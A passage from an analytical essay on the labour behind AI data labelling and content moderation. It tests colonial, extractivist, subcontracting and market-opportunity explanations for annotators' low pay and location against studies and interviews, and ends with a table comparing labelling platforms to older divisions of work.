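Their reply may be right about the origins of capitalism, but it doesn't explain why annotators' pay stays low today. The theory also applies as much to a phone user in London as to one in Nairobi, so it can't explain why so many annotators live in Nairobi. And labelling is work that clients order and pay for, even if they pay badly. The theory fits the photographs in ImageNet, which the team downloaded through search engines, better than it fits the labels, which the team bought. The theory would be much weaker if companies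 had to negotiate for personal data and people could refuse without losing access to services.

### Decolonial AI

*Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020) discusses annotators directly. Two of the researchers worked at the AI company DeepMind and the third at the University of Oxford. They use "coloniality" for patterns of power that outlast colonial rule, such as one region supplying cheap labour while another decides what to make with it.

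They call labelling "a complicated scenario". It can bring economic development and flexible work, but it also extracts labour and knowledge at very low pay, with little regard for working conditions. They argue that colonial history still affects labour law and the gap between rich and poor countries, and that companies profit from this gap by moving work abroad. Part of their evidence is that many annotators live in former colonies.

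That is weak evidence on its own. If 80 of the world's 100 lowest-wage countries were former colonies, a client that cared only about wages and picked ten of the 100 at random would end up in about eight former colonies. A better test would compare countries with similar wages and different colonial histories. The French researchers' comparison of Madagascar with Egypt came closest, but it was small, and Britain had once ruled Egypt. Comparing only countries with the same language would hide part of colonialism's effect, because French helps Malagasy workers win French orders and reached the island through colonial rule.

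Outsourced data work can involve both coloniality and labour arbitrage. A client may choose Kenya because wages there are low, and those wages may be low partly because of colonial rule. Mohamed and colleagues cite research linking present inequality to past colonial activity, though that research wasn't about data work. They also warn against reducing the world to North and South, and recommend combining their approach with others, including economic analysis.

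They also discuss "ethics dumping", in which companies do abroad what the law at home would forbid. Their example is Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that tested its tools in Nigerian and Kenyan elections, partly because data protection was weaker there. The idea suggests a more useful test for labelling than location, namely whether a contract would be legal in the client's own country. Much platform work passes this test, at least so far, because Mercor and Surge AI use similar contracts for Americans. An employee's wage of $1.50 an hour would be illegal in the United States, although living costs there are also much higher.

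### Platform extractivism

In Latin America, critics use "extractivism" to describe an economy that depends on extracting raw materials for export. *Platform Extractivism* (Posada, 2026) applies the idea to labelling. Posada argues that platforms took advantage of Venezuela's instability to extract value from people with few alternatives, and that inequalities left by colonialism made this possible. According to Data & Society's *We all do data work when we interact with AI*, his argument covers community knowledge and resources as well as labour.

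In *Data Work and Platform Extractivism*, an extract from the book, Posada (2026) says more about María and Rogelio, the couple whose family shared two computers. They had moved to Colombia, where María worked in a nail salon and Rogelio, a computer science teacher, sold goods in the street. The pandemic ended both jobs, and they went home. Their 13-year-old son then opened an account on Hive and earned 18 cents. Rogelio joined him and made just over $2 on his first day. In December 2020 a better-paid task brought the family $20 in one day, but the task soon disappeared and pay for others fell. By the following summer they couldn't reach the $5 a week that Hive required before it would pay out. They told Posada they were grateful for the income but could no longer live on it.

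The comparison with mining understates the platforms' power in one respect. A government can tax a mine or take it over because the ore stays where it is, whereas Hive could get its labels from another country. But the comparison is too harsh in another respect, since miners can extract ore only once, while people who label pictures for a year can do other work afterwards.

Posada's 38 interviews show how much families came to depend on the platforms, but not how they would have fared without them. His account would be weaker if annotators had left with savings or with skills that led to better jobs. It would also be weaker if the same terms of work were found in places without a crisis, and they have been. In Hendrix's (2026) interview, *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them*, Posada discusses a book that, by Hendrix's summary, describes gig-style terms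 reaching even doctors and lawyers.

Americans were doing tasks on Mechanical Turk years before Remotasks recruited anyone in Venezuela. These dates give little support to a defender who replies that companies tried these terms on vulnerable people abroad before using them at home. The crisis in Venezuela explains why so many people accepted the terms, but not where the terms came from.

### Digital apartheid

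Critics use the term "digital apartheid" to allege unequal protection as well as unequal pay. Pidoux and colleagues trace the phrase to El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi, an AI security researcher, who used it in a 2021 tweet about people outside the United States, Canada and Europe. In 2023 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and others applied it to the Horn of Africa, comparing harmful posts to an oil spill that African workers clean up "at the expense of their own well being".

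The argument is that moderators in Nairobi protect English-speaking users while people in their own region see hatred and incitement that nobody removes. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that a study of the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region, by a team that included Gebru and former moderators, found that Facebook supported only two of the country's roughly 100 languages. In one way this is stronger evidence of unequal treatment than low wages are, because a client can defend low wages by pointing to low rents, but low rents don't justify leaving a call to violence online. Facebook might answer that it earns less from these users, which would explain the neglect but not excuse it.

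South African apartheid separated people by race through law. No comparable law keeps Ethiopians from having a moderated Facebook, so the term "apartheid" describes the result better than the cause. It also fits moderation better than most labelling, because outlining cars for a German company doesn't leave anyone in Kenya less protected. If platforms spent as much on moderating a post in Tigrinya as on one in English, the claim of apartheid would lose its main support.

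Some of Pidoux and colleagues' own findings do not fit a simple division between foreign companies and African workers. Six of the 17 firms on their map have their headquarters in Africa. Problems with the local government have kept the African Content Moderators Union from registering formally, which blocks its access to independent funding. The researchers also note that AI outsourcing firms operate much like those in other industries and depend on clients in the same way.

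### Subcontracting as usual

Ahmad starts from that last observation. She accepts that the industry may evoke digital colonialism but considers its logic "central to capitalism". She points to an old problem for employers, who buy eight hours of someone's time without knowing how much work those hours will produce. The amount is especially uncertain when the work depends on judgement, as moderation does. Technology companies pass the problem to subcontractors, which train the workers, keep them productive and deal with any resistance.

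This explains several cases where colonial history seems to have played little part. Meta used a subcontractor's centre in Arizona as well as the one in Nairobi, and a Bulgarian company bought labels from a firm in Sofia. It also explains why local owners and governments, who want to keep the contract, may side with the foreign client.

Subcontracting can be normal business practice and still do harm. Ahmad regards the AI industry's treatment of workers as a structural result of capitalism, and compares it with clothing production, where unions have negotiated agreements with suppliers to reinstate dismissed workers and address sexual violence. She thinks such agreements are much harder to reach in AI, where unions are weak and confidentiality agreements hide the client and the rest of the supply chain.

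Her account would be hard to defend if clients kept buying from former colonies after equally good suppliers elsewhere had become cheaper. French orders in Madagascar are not clear evidence of this, because a shared language saves French clients money. A bigger weakness is that labour costs don't explain what a label scheme contains. A client looking for cheap workers has no financial reason to assume that every mail truck belongs to the US Postal Service.

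### Selling directly to foreign clients

Mainstream economics treats annotation as a voluntary exchange, according to *Discipline and Label* (2024), a critical history of the work. If both sides agree to a trade, both presumably expect to gain. Graham, Hjorth and Lehdonvirta note in *Digital labour and development* that a growing number of governments promote online work to bring jobs to places that need them.

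*The Global Platform Economy* (Lehdonvirta, Kässi and colleagues, 2018) makes the most careful case for this view. Before platforms, a designer working alone in Vietnam could hardly sell to a company in Chicago, because the client had never heard of her university or previous employers and couldn't tell whether she was any good. A large outsourcing firm could afford to build a reputation abroad, so she would probably have had to work for one. A platform shows the client her test results, ratings and number of completed projects.

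The researchers expected this information to matter most for people from poorer countries. A client who knows only that one designer is Canadian and another is Vietnamese may choose the Canadian. Once both have completed 50 projects, the client has less need to judge them by country.

A large freelancing platform gave the researchers its transaction records for March to August 2013. They analysed 4,927 writing projects and 5,140 graphic design projects, all paid by the hour and done for clients in the United States or Canada. In 2014 and 2015, they also interviewed 107 workers in the Philippines, Vietnam, Malaysia, South Africa, Kenya and Nigeria.

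The records supported their expectation. Good information about workers was associated with higher pay for everyone, but the gain was larger for workers in poorer countries. The number of completed projects, which the platform counted itself, predicted pay better than clients' ratings or workers' own claims. The average design project paid $11.06 an hour, while the average local wage in the designers' countries was $3.73. However, the wage data dated from 2008, and the online rate leaves out time spent looking for work.

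Online pay still rose with wages at home, so platforms did not remove the effect of living in a poor country. On the usual interpretation, the estimates imply that writers in a country with average wages ten times higher than another's would earn about twice as much online. This gap is much smaller than the one in local wages, but still large for the same type of work on the same site. The study therefore supports part of the opportunity account and part of its critics' case.

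This is weaker evidence about labelling, because these freelancers could propose their own rates and clients chose them individually. On Remotasks, clients didn't see workers' profiles, and a good record could lead to more tasks but didn't let workers ask for a higher price. Some interviewees did data entry, which is closer to labelling, but the pay analysis left it out. Lehdonvirta and colleagues also warn that workers who reach foreign clients only through a platform depend heavily on it. The opportunity account would be wrong about labelling if annotators with long, good records earned no more than newcomers, but testing this would require the platforms' own data.

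### China, the United States and workers who want the job

Much of China's labelling serves its own technology industry. *Whose AI Dream?* (2022) reports that the country has set up dozens of government-backed anti-poverty programmes with companies such as Alibaba and JD to bring labelling to remote and rural areas. When the company, the government and the annotators in such a programme are all Chinese, unequal power between countries can't explain the arrangement. Couldry and Mejias's theory covers China, but it also covers people in the country's rich cities, so it doesn't predict who will label for whom.

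Mohamed and colleagues' idea of a centre and a periphery could apply within a country, with a coastal city as the centre and an inland province as the periphery. India has a similar pattern. *Making Data Work Count* (2023) describes a Bangalore-based vendor that wins projects and sends them to six centres in smaller cities and towns. But if the idea covers every rich city that buys work from a poorer town, it is no longer specifically about colonialism. Ordinary subcontracting fits both countries better, although the Chinese government chose poor areas for political as well as economic reasons. The existence of the programmes doesn't show how much people earn in them.

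Low-paid American annotators are a problem for the colonial accounts too. Colonial history may help explain why an Egyptian annotator earns far less per hour than an American, but not why the American waits unpaid for tasks and relies on food aid. Where annotators live seems to affect their pay more than their terms of work.

Some people prefer this work to local jobs. Lehdonvirta and colleagues conclude that people choose platforms when these reward their skills better than a local employer would, and María and Rogelio's gratitude fits that. Suppose an hour of labelling is worth $5 to the client, and a local job pays 50 cents an hour. If the platform pays $1, the worker gains 50 cents and the client and platform share $4. In the same transaction, a supporter of the opportunity account will point to the worker's doubled pay and Posada to the $4.

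Workers' preference for this work shows that they gain from it, but not that the gains are divided fairly, and a crisis can change the division. If the local wage fell to 20 cents, the platform could cut its pay to 60 cents and people would still want the work. This is the strongest part of Posada's argument, and it holds even if nobody forced or deceived the workers.

### What platforms changed

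The five questions about older divisions of work show where labelling platforms differ from them.

| Question | On a labelling platform | Inherited or new |
|---|---|---|
| Who employs the workers? | Usually nobody; workers agree to separate tasks | Piecework is old, but agreements that last a minute are new |
| Who owns the workplace? | The workers, who provide the room, computer and connection | Inherited from home typing, on a much larger scale |
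| Who sets the price? | The client or the platform | Inherited, but software can now change the price from one task to the next |
| Who sees the whole product? | The client | Inherited, but workers often don't know who the client is |
| Can the supplier learn to design? | Annotators rarely can; a few vendors have | Mostly inherited from data entry |

Being contracted task by task feels newer in some countries than in others. Bot Populi's *Restructuring the platform economy* points out that informal work has long been normal for most people in poorer countries. An American who moves from a salaried job to Mercor loses protections that many Venezuelans or Kenyans never had. For these workers, the change is that informal work now connects them directly to some of the world's richest companies.

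Outsourcing firms still use older employment arrangements. Miceli and colleagues found that the Buenos Aires firm paid its annotators steady salaries to work in an office. It paid only the legal minimum of $1.70 an hour, which left workers well below the poverty line, and some complained that they couldn't work from home. In Pidoux and colleagues' survey, 37 of the 67 respondents had worked only on site and three had worked entirely from home. Steady contracts and shared workplaces therefore don't guarantee decent pay. Working alone at home is typical of platforms but not of all data work.

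Hiding the client from workers is a bigger change. Typists in Barbados could see that the tickets they were entering came from an airline. Posada told Democracy Now! (2026), in *Platform Extractivism*, that annotators saw only tasks, and that "the algorithm here is the manager". The platforms don't necessarily know who their workers are either. In University of California Press' *Q&A with Julián Posada, Author of "Platform Extractivism"*, he describes whole families sharing one account and individuals using several. Hive may not have known that a 13-year-old was labelling its road signs, whereas a factory owner could at least count the people on the floor and notice a child among them.

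Moving work to another country is not new, as the shift of typing work from Barbados to Beijing shows. Platforms have made it faster and cheaper, because they don't owe contractors the notice and redundancy pay that Sama owed its employees. That difference comes more from employment law than from technology.

The path from labelling to design is as weak as it was for the typists, and lack of education doesn't seem to be the reason. The five union officers who worked with Pidoux all have degrees, and entry-level annotators at the Indian centres typically do too. India's software firms also relied on graduates, but their programmers saw much more of a client's business. An annotator who sees only pictures and a menu, and has to keep even those secret, learns much less that would help in design work.

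It is hard to find a supplier in a poorer country that has moved from labelling data to designing systems, as i-flex moved from serving a bank to selling banking software. Even Cognizant, a large American company, couldn't move into more advanced work while it moderated content for Meta. Scale AI, which now builds AI applications for companies and governments, is the clearest counterexample. But it was based in San Francisco, with wealthy investors and direct contact with AI developers, and its move did little for the Venezuelans who had labelled its lidar scans.

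Annotators themselves can sometimes move up a little, as Nati did in Buenos Aires. At the Indian centres, senior annotators check other people's work.
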